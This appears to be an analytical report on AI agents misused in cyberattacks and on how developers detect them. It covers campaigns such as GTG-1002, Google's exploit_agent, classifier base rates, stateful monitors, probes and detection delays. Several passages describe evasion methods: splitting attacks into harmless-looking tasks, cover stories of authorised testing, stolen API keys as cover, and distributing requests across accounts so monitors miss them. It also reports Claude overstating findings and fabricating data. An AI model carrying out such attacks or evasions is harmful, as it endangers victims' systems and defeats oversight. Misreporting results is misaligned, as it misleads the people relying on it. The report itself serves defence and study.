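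Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get the models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He wondered why the models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time. Anthropic's explanation is that the framework broke the attack into small tasks that each looked like legitimate security work. Tentler's question also treats a share of the work as a success rate, though a model can do 90% of the work in an attack and still fail to get the attacker anything.

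GTG-1002 mostly failed. If "a handful" of successes means five, about one attempt in six worked. That rate is hard to judge because nobody publishes how often human spies get into well-defended technology companies. The low success rate is a good reason to doubt that Claude was an outstanding hacker, but only a weak reason to doubt that it worked mostly alone. An operator who spends only minutes on each attempt can tolerate many failures.

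A threat researcher at the security company Huntress, who goes by Russian Panda, told The Stack's readers that it was interesting to see attackers "automate the boring stuff", which may be the best short description of the campaign.

### When the model was wrong

Anthropic itself raised one of the strongest objections, writing that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" and calling this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It gave no error rate.

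Anthropic wrote that the operators had to validate all of Claude's claimed results carefully, but in its examples they spent between two and twenty minutes reviewing hours of work. Perhaps they checked only the important results, or the framework did some of the checking. The examples may also leave out time that people spent on false leads, in which case the human share of the work was larger than it looks.

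How much work it takes to discover an error depends on the task. An attacker can find out that a password Claude reported doesn't work by trying it, but somebody has to read a dull document to discover that Claude was wrong to judge it valuable intelligence. Agents should therefore need less supervision when breaking in than when deciding what is worth stealing. In GTG-1002, however, Claude had the most freedom when deciding what was worth stealing.

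By 2026 some attackers had automated the checking of their agents' findings. According to Anthropic, GTG-50020, the thief who targeted AI companies, had agents' findings retested for working access before they went into a report. GTG-10007, the group that included two undergraduates, told its agents to provide evidence for any flaw they claimed to find. These checks remove one of the main reasons for keeping a person involved, although they do not make the model more accurate.

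Errors can also reveal that an attacker is using AI. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity concluded with high confidence that a group it tracked, probably linked to China, was using language models. The Stack reported that Volexity's evidence included the group's "nonsensical decisions".

### Degrees of autonomy in September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report improves on the earlier practice of giving each campaign a percentage by placing the cases on a range.

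| What the AI did | What people did | Anthropic's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to write malware, phishing kits and surveillance tools | Carried out the operation | Actors who used Claude conversationally |
| Ran commands on victims' networks and copied data | Chose each target | GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group |
| Worked against several victims in parallel for hours or days | Gave minimal input or supervision | GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 |
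| Ran as a scheduled job | Nothing while the job ran | GTG-10007's collection of public documents; GTG-20006's renewal of stolen access |

Autonomy is better judged by task than by group or campaign. GTG-20006 appears twice because its operators directed the break-ins but left the upkeep to scheduled jobs. GTG-50020's operator also supervised some work more closely than the rest, writing a separate scope file for each target in one workflow but letting agents in another look for flaws in live systems and exploit them without supervision.

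The last row may be less impressive than some of the others. Computers have run scheduled jobs unattended for decades, and renewing an access token takes no judgment. Working through an unfamiliar network for a day is much harder, even if a person checks on the agent occasionally.

Anthropic adds the caveat that people still chose the targets and handled the money. However, GTG-10007 had begun to automate some of the target selection. People selected the industries to look at, and each round of automated reconnaissance added targets for the next.

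The second caveat is that the AI's autonomy doesn't determine how much harm an operation does. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. In an earlier example, from Anthropic's August 2025 report, Claude was only an assistant in a nine-month campaign against Vietnam.

Autonomy mainly changes an attacker's costs. As an invented example, suppose one extortion attempt in ten succeeds and each attempt costs $5,000 in labour. Attacking anyone who would pay less than $50,000 then loses money on average. If agents reduce the cost to $500, the threshold falls to $5,000, and many more small businesses become worth attacking. Each attack is no worse than before, but there are likely to be more of them. Anthropic expects this kind of shift towards high-volume attacks that need little human attention.

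### Did Google and Anthropic disagree?

On 8 September 2026, Google wrote that it had "not yet observed" attackers using "fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild", according to Help Net Security. Google added that attackers might be moving in that direction. Two days later, Anthropic's report described operations that "ran autonomously, with minimal human input or supervision".

The two companies mostly seem to have meant different things. Google wrote that the agents in the six-hour credential theft managed their scanning "without manual intervention", yet it evidently did not count that campaign as fully autonomous, presumably because a person had broken in first and prepared the instructions. Google appears to have reserved the term for attacks with no, or almost no, human involvement. Anthropic's cases would not qualify by that standard either, since Anthropic wrote that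 people were still choosing targets and reviewing results.

GTG-50020's unsupervised workflow probably does qualify under a narrower definition that covers only searching for flaws and attacking them. Even then, the two statements do not contradict each other, because Google was describing what it had observed and could not see Anthropic's account records.

### Google's finding of 16 November 2026

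Ten weeks later Google reported that it had found attackers automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". The evidence was a framework called exploit_agent, which Google found on a server its operator had left exposed, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The framework was connected to several AI models, some commercial and some running locally. When the maker of a popular web application released a security fix, exploit_agent analyzed the changes, inferred the likely flaw, wrote an attack and launched it.

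These are n-day flaws, which have a fix that many people have not installed. They suit an agent well because the fix narrows the search to a small amount of code, and the agent can quickly find out whether its attack works. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google thinks attackers may find exploiting n-day flaws more efficient than hunting for unknown ones.

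The server also held stolen data, apparently mainly from French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name the operator or say how many victims there were. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* pointed out that Google also did not establish that any of the data was stolen using an attack written by exploit_agent. The server also contained password-guessing scripts, which could account for some of the thefts. A Russian comment in a configuration file described the framework as a "pilot", so the operator may still have been trying it out. Another comment was an instruction to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". This sounds like a coding assistant's advice to its user, so AI may also have helped build the framework.

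Google has therefore shown that someone built and ran a system meant to work without a person in these two stages, but not how well the system worked. The November claim covers two stages of an attack rather than all of them, so it is narrower than the reversal of Google's September statement that Riley describes. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* also reported that Google distinguished its cases from attacks that are autonomous from start to finish. Google's announcement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" is stronger than this evidence supports, and it accompanied a promotion for Google's own security products.

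A campaign against PaperCut, which makes print-management software, did far more demonstrable damage. The security firm GreyNoise reported in September 2026 that an attacker had used hundreds of AI agents to break into at least 440 PaperCut servers belonging to 395 organisations in 48 countries. NDTV reported that the attacker went from an empty workspace to the first successful break-in in just under four hours, and later compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Google's case may have involved less human direction, but GreyNoise's has a count of victims, so ranking the two by autonomy alone would misjudge which was more serious.

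Most of the other intrusions in Google's November report were only partly automated. Attackers used free agent frameworks, designed for legitimate security testing, for individual steps. One attacker used one framework, CAIRN, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using another, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors.

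The report also covered other kinds of automation. A commercial contractor was using Gemini to help build a platform that would run more than 100,000 social media accounts, with models imitating ordinary browsing before the accounts began to post. The contractor planned to sell the platform to its own government and to foreign clients. A suspected North Korean group tampered with Claude Code's settings at cryptocurrency companies so that starting the assistant would install a backdoor. The group used the AI tool to deliver malware and did not need it to make any decisions.

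Models were still making mistakes, too. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attacks using those flaws appeared online, but they did not work. Security researchers had to check each one, which can take much longer than the few seconds of computing needed to produce it.

OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* reports that Google predicted attacks with almost no human involvement within one to three months, which would mean by mid-February 2027. For now, Google wrote, the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and the traffic and code they leave behind make them easier for a victim's security team to detect.

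## Why is misuse by agents harder to detect than misuse in chat?

An attacker's agents can be easy to notice on a victim's network and still look ordinary to the company that runs the model. The company receives a long series of technical requests, most of which could have come from a programmer or a security tester. In chat misuse, the model's answer is often harmful in itself, such as a scam message or a fake news article, so an investigator can learn a lot by reading it. But a command that lists the accounts on a computer is harmful only if the owner hasn't agreed to it, and an investigator can't tell that from the command alone.

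### How developers catch chat misuse

Detection usually starts with classifiers that score users' requests and the model's answers. In March 2026 OpenAI described a two-stage version in the system card, or safety document, for its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. A fast classifier checks whether an exchange relates to cybersecurity. If it does, a second model that can reason about safety rules rates the risk of the response and determines whether the user may see it. This second model distinguishes harmful actions, such as stealing data from somebody else's systems, from "dual-use" work, which can help both attackers and defenders.

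A single flagged message is rarely conclusive. OpenAI also counts flags by account, and accounts that pass certain thresholds get further automated analysis and sometimes human review. The company may then warn the user, restrict their access or ban them.

Classifiers mostly find the kinds of misuse their designers anticipated. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool that summarises conversations and groups similar ones, so analysts can notice unfamiliar patterns without reading everyone's chats. Anthropic used it to find the Russian-speaking developer whose malware turned up on VirusTotal within two hours.

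Investigators can also connect accounts through technical traces. The North Korean hackers whom Anthropic stopped before they entered a prompt were using internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic later improved its tools for comparing such traces with activity on its own service.

Human investigators still found some of the worst cases. Anthropic credits "ad hoc threat hunting", in which investigators look for suspicious activity instead of waiting for an alert, with uncovering the nine-month campaign against Vietnam and, apparently, the extortionist GTG-2002. After GTG-2002, Anthropic began work on a new detection method so that its standard enforcement system would catch similar behaviour, which suggests that the system had missed this case.

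### Why most flagged accounts are innocent

Even a good classifier mostly flags innocent people, because so few users are malicious. In a hypothetical example, a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It therefore flags 95 malicious accounts and about 5,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts are malicious.

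The classifier is still useful, since it has improved the odds from one in 10,000 to about one in 54. But the developer can't ban every account the classifier flags. If each account takes 15 minutes to review, one employee will need about 32 working weeks to review them all.

Catching the last five malicious accounts would barely change the proportion, while halving the false alarm rate would nearly double it. This is a good reason to tune a classifier to avoid false alarms, even if it then misses some attacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) made this choice in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. When developing detectors for requests to help with cyberattacks, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as serious as a missed attack.

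### What evidence from many sessions adds

Suppose the developer in the example examines several weeks of activity on each flagged account. This second check keeps the flag on 90% of the malicious accounts and 2% of the innocent ones.

| Stage of the invented example | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the classifier | 95 | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
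| After several weeks of activity | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

Reviewers can now check the remaining accounts in just over a week, and nearly half of those accounts are malicious. But the developer misses about 14 malicious accounts instead of five.

The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. A lecturer who triggers the classifier by asking about malware will probably also trigger a second check that looks for talk of malware. A different kind of evidence helps more, such as a link to a known criminal server or the same false persona in several accounts.

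*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) uses fake remote workers as an example. Their requests for help with cover letters and interview questions look innocent individually, so the developer has to compare many users' activity to recognise the scheme. The researchers write of the "impossibility" of detecting misuse from individual prompts. That is too strong when someone openly asks for ransomware, but it seems right when a careful person has divided up the task.

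Developers can use this evidence only if they keep it. Some business customers have "zero data retention", which means the developer does not store their requests. OpenAI limits human review to services without this arrangement. For most other cyber traffic, it relies on blocking high-risk messages individually, unless the customer has joined its programme for verified security professionals. Zero data retention protects confidential work but makes misuse harder to detect, especially with agents whose purpose may become clear only over several days.

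### Ordinary steps and authorised tests

Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's framework had split its attack into tasks that each looked legitimate, and that the agents doing them lacked the wider context. A classifier that scores one exchange at a time also lacks that context.

The number of suspicious techniques an account uses is a weak guide to how dangerous it is. In a study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.27 between the number of techniques an actor used and the actor's risk score. A system that ranked accounts by number of techniques would put many minor offenders above more dangerous ones. To pick out the most dangerous, it would have to recognise a sequence of actions, such as an agent finding a password, using it on another machine, and then copying data.

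Long sessions also produce more false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests and an honest programmer's agent makes 200 requests a day. If the errors were independent, the programmer would have about a 63% chance of at least one flag on any given day. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a developer still has to tolerate more flags from agents than from people who type a few questions, and attackers benefit from that tolerance.

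Security testing also makes the sequence ambiguous. Companies pay testers to break into their systems, and testers use the same scanners, password tools and attack code as criminals. Unlike criminals, testers have the owner's permission, but it is usually in a contract that the model's developer never sees. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 both claimed to be doing security testing. A ransom note or an attempt to sell stolen data would expose the lie, but usually only after the break-in.

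### Parallel agents and several providers

Agents also make it easy to divide the work. The Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 routinely used what Anthropic calls "agent swarms", in which a lead agent broke a job into pieces and passed them to many other agents working at the same time. Each piece can have its own conversation, and an attacker can spread the conversations across several accounts.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), researchers built a system of agents that divided difficult hacking tasks among separate user accounts. A standard monitor with a modest false alarm rate almost always caught a task when all its pieces stayed in one conversation, but it caught only 20% of tasks when the system spread the pieces over several accounts.

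The researchers then built a "stateful" monitor, which keeps information about earlier requests and can connect activity across accounts. It caught the distributed attacks 30% earlier than standard monitors and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. It also helped against jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its rules) in a two-month exercise where people tried to defeat it, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak in different accounts.

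The 20% detection rate comes from an attack that researchers designed to be hard to detect, so careless criminals would probably be detected more often. The 30% improvement is in timing, and an attacker could still do a lot of damage before the alarm. Even so, the drop in detection from almost always to one in five is large, and the monitor failed because no single account contained enough of the attack.

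A stateful monitor at one company still cannot link activity there to activity at another company. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* considers an attacker who runs a weaker model on their own computer and pays for access to a stronger one. The stronger model's developer receives only the difficult parts of the job, in a form that looks harmless. Real attackers already combine models, as the hacktivist GTG-50029 did.

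### Instructions in saved files

A person misusing a chatbot normally has to explain what they want, and that explanation is valuable evidence. A coding agent can read its instructions from a file, so its operator can say very little in each new message. Anthropic reported that GTG-2002's standing file also contained the cover story about authorised testing and served as background to every exchange.

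GTG-10007 also saved its target lists, stolen passwords and the state of each operation so a new session could resume a campaign. An investigator who read only that session would not see how the campaign began.

Anthropic also found that influence operations had reused files of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. In the Russian operation in the Central African Republic, the reused templates suggested that the operators had done most of their planning before they sent Claude anything.

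Saved files can help investigators because when an agent reads a file, the text goes to the model, and the developer can search for the same text in other accounts. The bigger problem is that part of the plan never reaches the model. For example, GTG-1002's framework determined when to move from one phase to the next, so the developer had to reconstruct that logic from the separate requests.

### Stolen keys as cover

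A stolen API key makes it harder for investigators to identify who is using it, because the name, payment details and history on the account belong to the customer it was stolen from. Anthropic writes that thieves gain something to sell, computing that someone else pays for, and cover for their activity.

Several actors in its September 2026 report switched to stolen keys as soon as they had them. The ShinyHunters affiliates moved their attacks to keys from companies they had broken into, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. GTG-50020, which targeted AI companies, switched automatically from its own keys to its victims'. The hacktivist alternated among stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with the key owners' traffic.

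Anthropic says that in each of these cases the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not break into its systems. People often expose keys by accident in public code, phone apps and websites. Others lose them when they try to buy cheap access to a model. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold what it claimed was discounted access to Claude but secretly sent buyers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the buyers' real Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers.

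Resellers also complicate detection because they can send many strangers' requests through one stolen key. An investigator may then find a student's homework, a company's customer service and an intrusion under the same account.

Banning the account is also less attractive when its owner is innocent, because the ban could shut down a business's product. OpenAI lets companies that build on its models attach an identifier for each of their users, so that it can act against one user without cutting off the rest. But the identifier is optional, and someone who has stolen the company's API key has no reason to supply an accurate one.

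A change in behaviour is therefore the best remaining clue. If a shop's customer-service key is suddenly used to examine a foreign government's network, the theft is fairly obvious. The theft is much harder to notice if the key belongs to a programming service whose customers do all sorts of technical work.

### More records than people can read

The invented example above allowed 15 minutes to review each account, which might be enough for a few chats. An agent's record can contain thousands of commands and their results. If each review takes three hours, reviewing the 186 accounts left after both checks will take about 14 working weeks, and new ones will arrive in the meantime.

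One of GTG-10007's research workflows made thousands of calls to a decompiler, a program that turns compiled software into something closer to readable code. A person reading these calls would learn very little from most of them. Developers therefore need software to do more of the reading, as Anthropic did when it used Claude to investigate GTG-1002. This saves time, but an automated summary can leave out the one command that matters, and a person still has to decide whether to cut off a customer.

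### What agents make easier to see

The long records can also help investigators, who could use the notes Claude kept during GTG-1002 to identify the victims and work out what to check on their networks.

Agents are also repetitive. Most of the calls in GTG-10007's workflow were back-to-back decompiler requests, and its document collectors ran on a schedule. Anthropic says it eventually detected GTG-1002 because the activity was sustained, even though the individual requests had seemed legitimate. The speed of the activity was also suspicious.

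Free attack frameworks may make some operations easier to recognise, because people who download the same framework are likely to produce similar sequences of requests. A detector built after one case could therefore find others. But legitimate testers use these frameworks too, and an actor with the skill to write their own will not match the pattern.

Most of these advantages help after an account has drawn attention. They are more useful for establishing what happened and whom to warn than for finding the account among many others.

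### New safeguards in 2025 and 2026

In response to GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers, built an early-detection prototype, and worked on ways to investigate operations spread over many agents. Guru and colleagues reported that by June 2026, Anthropic's most capable models also had safeguards that blocked requests for prohibited activities such as ransomware development.

In September Anthropic described automated detections based on "behavioral signatures", meaning an actor's recurring habits, which are harder to change than an email address. It had built one set of these detections from the Central African case. The company announced them without giving figures for how much misuse they catch or how often they flag innocent users.

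Kramár and colleagues at Google tested probes, which are small classifiers that examine the numbers inside a model as it processes a request. The model calculates those numbers anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model to read the text. The table compares their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they used as a classifier.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
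|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations of several turns wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that emerged over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
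| Attack requests that another model had disguised missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts, so the confusion of attackers with legitimate testers is measurable. The share of attacks it missed was also three times as high for gradual attacks as for short ones. Its best result was on very long prompts, which matter because agents often have to read a lot of code. Two older designs the researchers tested missed 88% and 99% of the attack requests in such prompts.

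Using the probe and Gemini together worked better than using either alone. The probe handled the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to Gemini, although the uncertainty in these results was large. Kramár and colleagues wrote that their work had informed the probes now running in Gemini. But they tested requests rather than an agent's actions, and many test conversations were synthetic. The figures are useful for comparing detectors, but they don't measure the share of real attackers that Google catches. The researchers also acknowledged that their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the detector.

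When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, it sent some suspicious requests to an older model and acknowledged on its *Cyber Safety* page that this could affect legitimate security work. With GPT-5.4 Thinking the following month, OpenAI stopped rerouting requests and began blocking individual messages in some services. More recently, OpenAI warned on its *Cybersecurity checks* page that it may temporarily limit access to its specialised cyber models while it reviews suspicious activity.

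The performance figures in the GPT-5.4 card measure the model's own behaviour. On difficult examples from real use, its answers complied with OpenAI's cyber policy 97.8% of the time, compared with 96.6% for GPT-5.2 and 86.6% for GPT-5.1. On synthetic examples it did slightly worse than GPT-5.2. The card gives no catch rate or false alarm rate for the two-stage monitor, and both are needed to repeat the base-rate calculation with real numbers.

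### Verified access for security professionals

OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some users to prove who they are. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced OpenAI's programme on 5 February, and Anthropic introduced its own in April with Claude Opus 4.7. The companies want to identify legitimate security professionals in advance so that they can block risky requests from everyone else with fewer false alarms.

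The blocks annoyed some users immediately. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Claude's safeguards blocked the request. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* page also says that approved users may find legitimate work blocked.

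Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels. The first covers defensive work and is open to individuals who show identity documents. The second is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks. The third is for tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applicants for it together with the US government. Extortion and several other activities remain prohibited at every level. Participants generally have to let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse.

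The rules also address stolen keys. At the first level, API keys must expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic won't allow them at all. A seven-day limit would have interrupted the ShinyHunters affiliates, who used one key for three weeks, unless they were still inside the victim's systems and could take the replacement key. But the rules apply only to participants, and attackers can steal keys from any customer.

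Identity checks cannot establish intent, either. Anthropic reported that one ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 rewards for reporting security flaws to two companies the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. The first level of verified access is open to people who report security flaws for a living. If someone like this affiliate passed the checks, Anthropic would at least have a real name and a record of what they did.

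## Were the campaigns caught in time?

By the time Anthropic finished banning GTG-1002's accounts, the group had broken into a handful of the roughly 30 organisations it targeted and had apparently passed some of its access to other teams. Whether Anthropic caught this campaign in time depends on what a developer can reasonably be expected to prevent.

The strictest test is whether the developer acted before the misuse harmed anyone. An easier one is whether it acted before the campaign ended, so that at least some of the intended victims escaped. A third is whether it acted before other attackers adopted the method. A developer can do well on one test and badly on another, so each needs a separate answer.

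### What the dates show

All three answers depend on dates, and the reports give few of them. In the table, "not given" means the developer did not publish the date, and "inferred" means the date comes from other details of the case.

| Case | Type | First misuse | Noticed | Banned | Published | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean fake-interview hackers | Chat | 22 October 2024, when they opened accounts | Same day | Same day | 27 August 2025 | None through Claude |
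| Empowering Ghana | Chat | Not given | Not given | November 2024 | February 2025 | Election posts with few real comments |
| GTG-54002, fake newsrooms | Chat | Not given; mid-2025 inferred | Not given | Not given | 10 September 2026 | At least 8,913 articles |
| Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Chat | Not given | Not given | Not given | 10 September 2026 | Daily broadcasts |
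| Bogus Bylines | Chat | Not given; July 2025 or earlier inferred | Not given | Not given | 8 October 2026 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| GTG-2002 | Agents | Not given | June 2025 | Not given | 27 August 2025 | At least 17 organisations targeted, data stolen |
| GTG-1002 | Agents | Not given; early September 2025 inferred | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | 13 November 2025 | A handful of organisations breached |
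| GTG-50014 | Agents | Not given | Not given | Not given | 10 September 2026 | Over a terabyte taken from one victim |
| GTG-50029 | Agents | Spring 2026 | Not given | Not given | 10 September 2026 | Internal access to at least 14 organisations |
| GTG-20006 | Agents | Not given | Not given | Not given | 10 September 2026 | Mail taken from at least eight organisations |
| Copying of OpenAI's models | Mass querying | 1 July 2026 | Not given | By 28 July 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 16,000 extraction requests in two days; success rate not given |

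Only three of the eleven cases have a date for when the developer noticed the misuse. One is GTG-2002, whose date Anthropic mentioned only in passing in the November report on GTG-1002.

Detection delays are known only roughly, and only for a few cases. Anthropic's automated checks caught two of the North Korean accounts immediately. The company noticed GTG-1002 within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm, though there may have been earlier attacks it could not confirm. Nobody outside the company can say whether the delay for GTG-2002 was a week or several months.

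Disclosure delays are a little easier to work out. GTG-2002 became public eight to thirteen weeks after Anthropic found it in June, depending on the exact day. GTG-1002 became public about eight and a half weeks after Anthropic noticed it, or about seven weeks after the ten-day investigation ended. The case study on the North Korean hackers took ten months to appear, but there was little urgency because they had not managed to enter a prompt.

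The timing of the 2026 cases is vaguer. As with GTG-54002, the period covered by Anthropic's September report allows a delay of ten days to nine months. Anthropic writes in the hacking chapter that it disrupted those operations "over the past six months", so the longest delay for them would be about six months. GTG-50029 is the only hacking case in that report with even an approximate start date. It ran for a month in the spring, so the report probably came out at least ten weeks after the campaign ended.

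Anthropic published a separate report on GTG-1002 fairly quickly. In 2026 it covered five hacking groups in a single collection, along with propaganda, surveillance and weapons cases. A collection makes cases easier to compare, but it delays publication of those the company finishes early.

### The best-dated case

The best timeline in the literature is for a distillation campaign against OpenAI itself. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers do this legitimately with their own models, but a competitor can send huge numbers of questions to another company's model and train on the answers to copy its abilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract hidden reasoning, the record a model keeps while working through a task, which OpenAI normally withholds from users.

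The effort to copy OpenAI's model capabilities began at a low volume on 1 July 2026, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. On 24 and 25 July it rose to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI then found related activity across more than 15,000 users and had fully disrupted it by 28 July. OpenAI published its account on 30 September.

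The campaign ended 27 days after the first observed activity, and publication came 64 days later. OpenAI did not say when it noticed the campaign, but the surge on 24 July is the most likely trigger. If so, OpenAI took only about four days to shut down a network of 15,000 users, but it had either missed the quieter activity of the previous three weeks or not considered it urgent. An attacker who kept the volume low might have lasted much longer.

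OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. It is also unclear how much reasoning the operators obtained in those 27 days, because OpenAI gave no success rate and wrote that the attempts were "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

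Outside researchers were studying the same weakness at almost the same time. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and reported their findings to the companies. OpenAI confirmed the problem. No account of the case establishes whether the researchers' report helped OpenAI find the campaign.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a similar case. In late June 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of a distillation campaign that had lasted from 22 April to 5 June. The campaign involved more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million exchanges, or about 640,000 exchanges a day, according to Risky Business, the newsletter that carried Uren's article. Anthropic went public within about three weeks of the campaign's last day, faster than for any hacking case in the table.

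These comparisons make the developers look somewhat better than they should. Distillation is unusually visible because it requires many similar requests, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence because the attack is on its own product. When an agent breaks into a hospital, the most important evidence is in the hospital's systems. OpenAI needed up to 27 days for distillation, so it would be optimistic to expect much less for a break-in.

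### Hours against weeks

Anthropic reported breaches that took two to three hours, so a detection delay of two weeks is usually too long to protect the first victim. But comparing the two slightly overstates the problem, because attackers often use the model for some time before they break into anything.

A developer that recognises an attacker's preparations has days or weeks to act, instead of the hours it has if it recognises only the break-in. GTG-50014's French-speaking affiliate had to collect and search 1.8 million apps before it could use the stolen passwords. GTG-20006 compiled lists of people to deceive and registered web addresses. Even in GTG-1002, Claude spent an hour or more studying a target before the operator approved a break-in.

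A hypothetical example shows how much a developer's speed matters. Suppose an attacker spends five days preparing with a model's help and then breaches one organisation a day for 25 days. A developer that stops the attacker at the end of the fourth day prevents every breach. If it takes 14 days, nine organisations are breached. If it takes 27 days, as OpenAI did in July, 22 are. A report published two months later is too late to help any of the 25, although it may help other attackers' targets.

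Real campaigns rarely run at such an even pace. GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, so a developer that needed a week to notice would have done so only after the attacks were over. The attacker in the PaperCut case compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Only an automatic block could intervene that quickly, but it would have to act on very little evidence and would also interrupt some legitimate testers.

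A developer can warn victims privately long before it publishes a report, as Anthropic did in the GTG-1002 case. Those victims may therefore have known about the campaign during the two months before publication, but other potential targets had no public account of the method.

### Who noticed first?

Some of the most useful leads came from outside the companies. All Eyes on Wagner had shown that the Wagner Group created and funded a Central African radio station in 2017. Claude's records contained the station's scripts, employment contracts and forged government documents. But Anthropic credits its review of the account used to write the station's propaganda to a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, whose reporting also confirmed who was involved.

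OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about people in Kenya who had returned to OpenAI's service after a ban. Anthropic found an account producing political posts in batches of exactly 50, mostly praising a minister and attacking the opposition. It rated the operation Category One on the Breakout Scale. This simple arrangement between competitors worked well, since the people behind the operation would otherwise have had a fresh start with each company.

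Outside tips led to these two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic credits its own detections or investigations with the other seven. OpenAI got its lead in the possible Cambodian scam mentioned earlier from Meta, which owns WhatsApp. Anthropic found many of the accounts belonging to fraudulent North Korean remote workers through public reporting, then more through private exchanges with other companies.

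Anthropic explains how it learned of each influence operation, but not how it learned of any of the five hacking groups. In the cases that involved stolen API keys, the first person to notice could have been a customer with an unexpectedly large bill. If so, the three weeks for which GTG-50014 used one key would have depended more on how often the customer checked its bills than on how well Anthropic's classifiers worked.

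It is also unclear whether Microsoft or Anthropic first noticed the hotel Wi-Fi attackers. Microsoft was first to warn hotels publicly, publishing its account of the attacks in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic described GTG-20006's use of the same method six to ten weeks later. But Anthropic may have banned the group and passed on what it knew before July, and outsiders can't tell without the date of the ban.

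Two cases from early 2026 are more awkward for the developers, because other companies made them public.

In February, the Israeli security company Gambit Security said that an unknown hacker had used Claude against several Mexican government agencies. Bloomberg reported that the activity began in December 2025 and lasted about a month, and that the hacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Some of the agencies said they found no sign of a breach. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

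That reply suggests Anthropic acted on Gambit's findings, although it does not rule out an earlier internal alert. If Gambit noticed first, the campaign ran for its full month before anyone at Anthropic understood what it was. The hacking chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 report does not mention Mexico, so it does not settle the question.

Amazon's threat-intelligence team reported the other case on 20 February 2026. A Russian-speaking attacker, apparently seeking money, had used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on weak passwords and login pages left open to the internet, and tended to give up on organisations with better defences. Amazon dated the activity from 11 January to 18 February.

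The attacker therefore had more than five weeks. Amazon did not name the AI services, so it is not known whether their developers had noticed anything or banned anyone. Amazon published two days after the last activity it described, whereas Anthropic took about seven weeks after finishing its investigation of GTG-1002. Amazon's speed shows that a useful public account can appear within days, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because Amazon had found the attacker's tools and could describe them without first reconstructing months of someone's conversations with a model.

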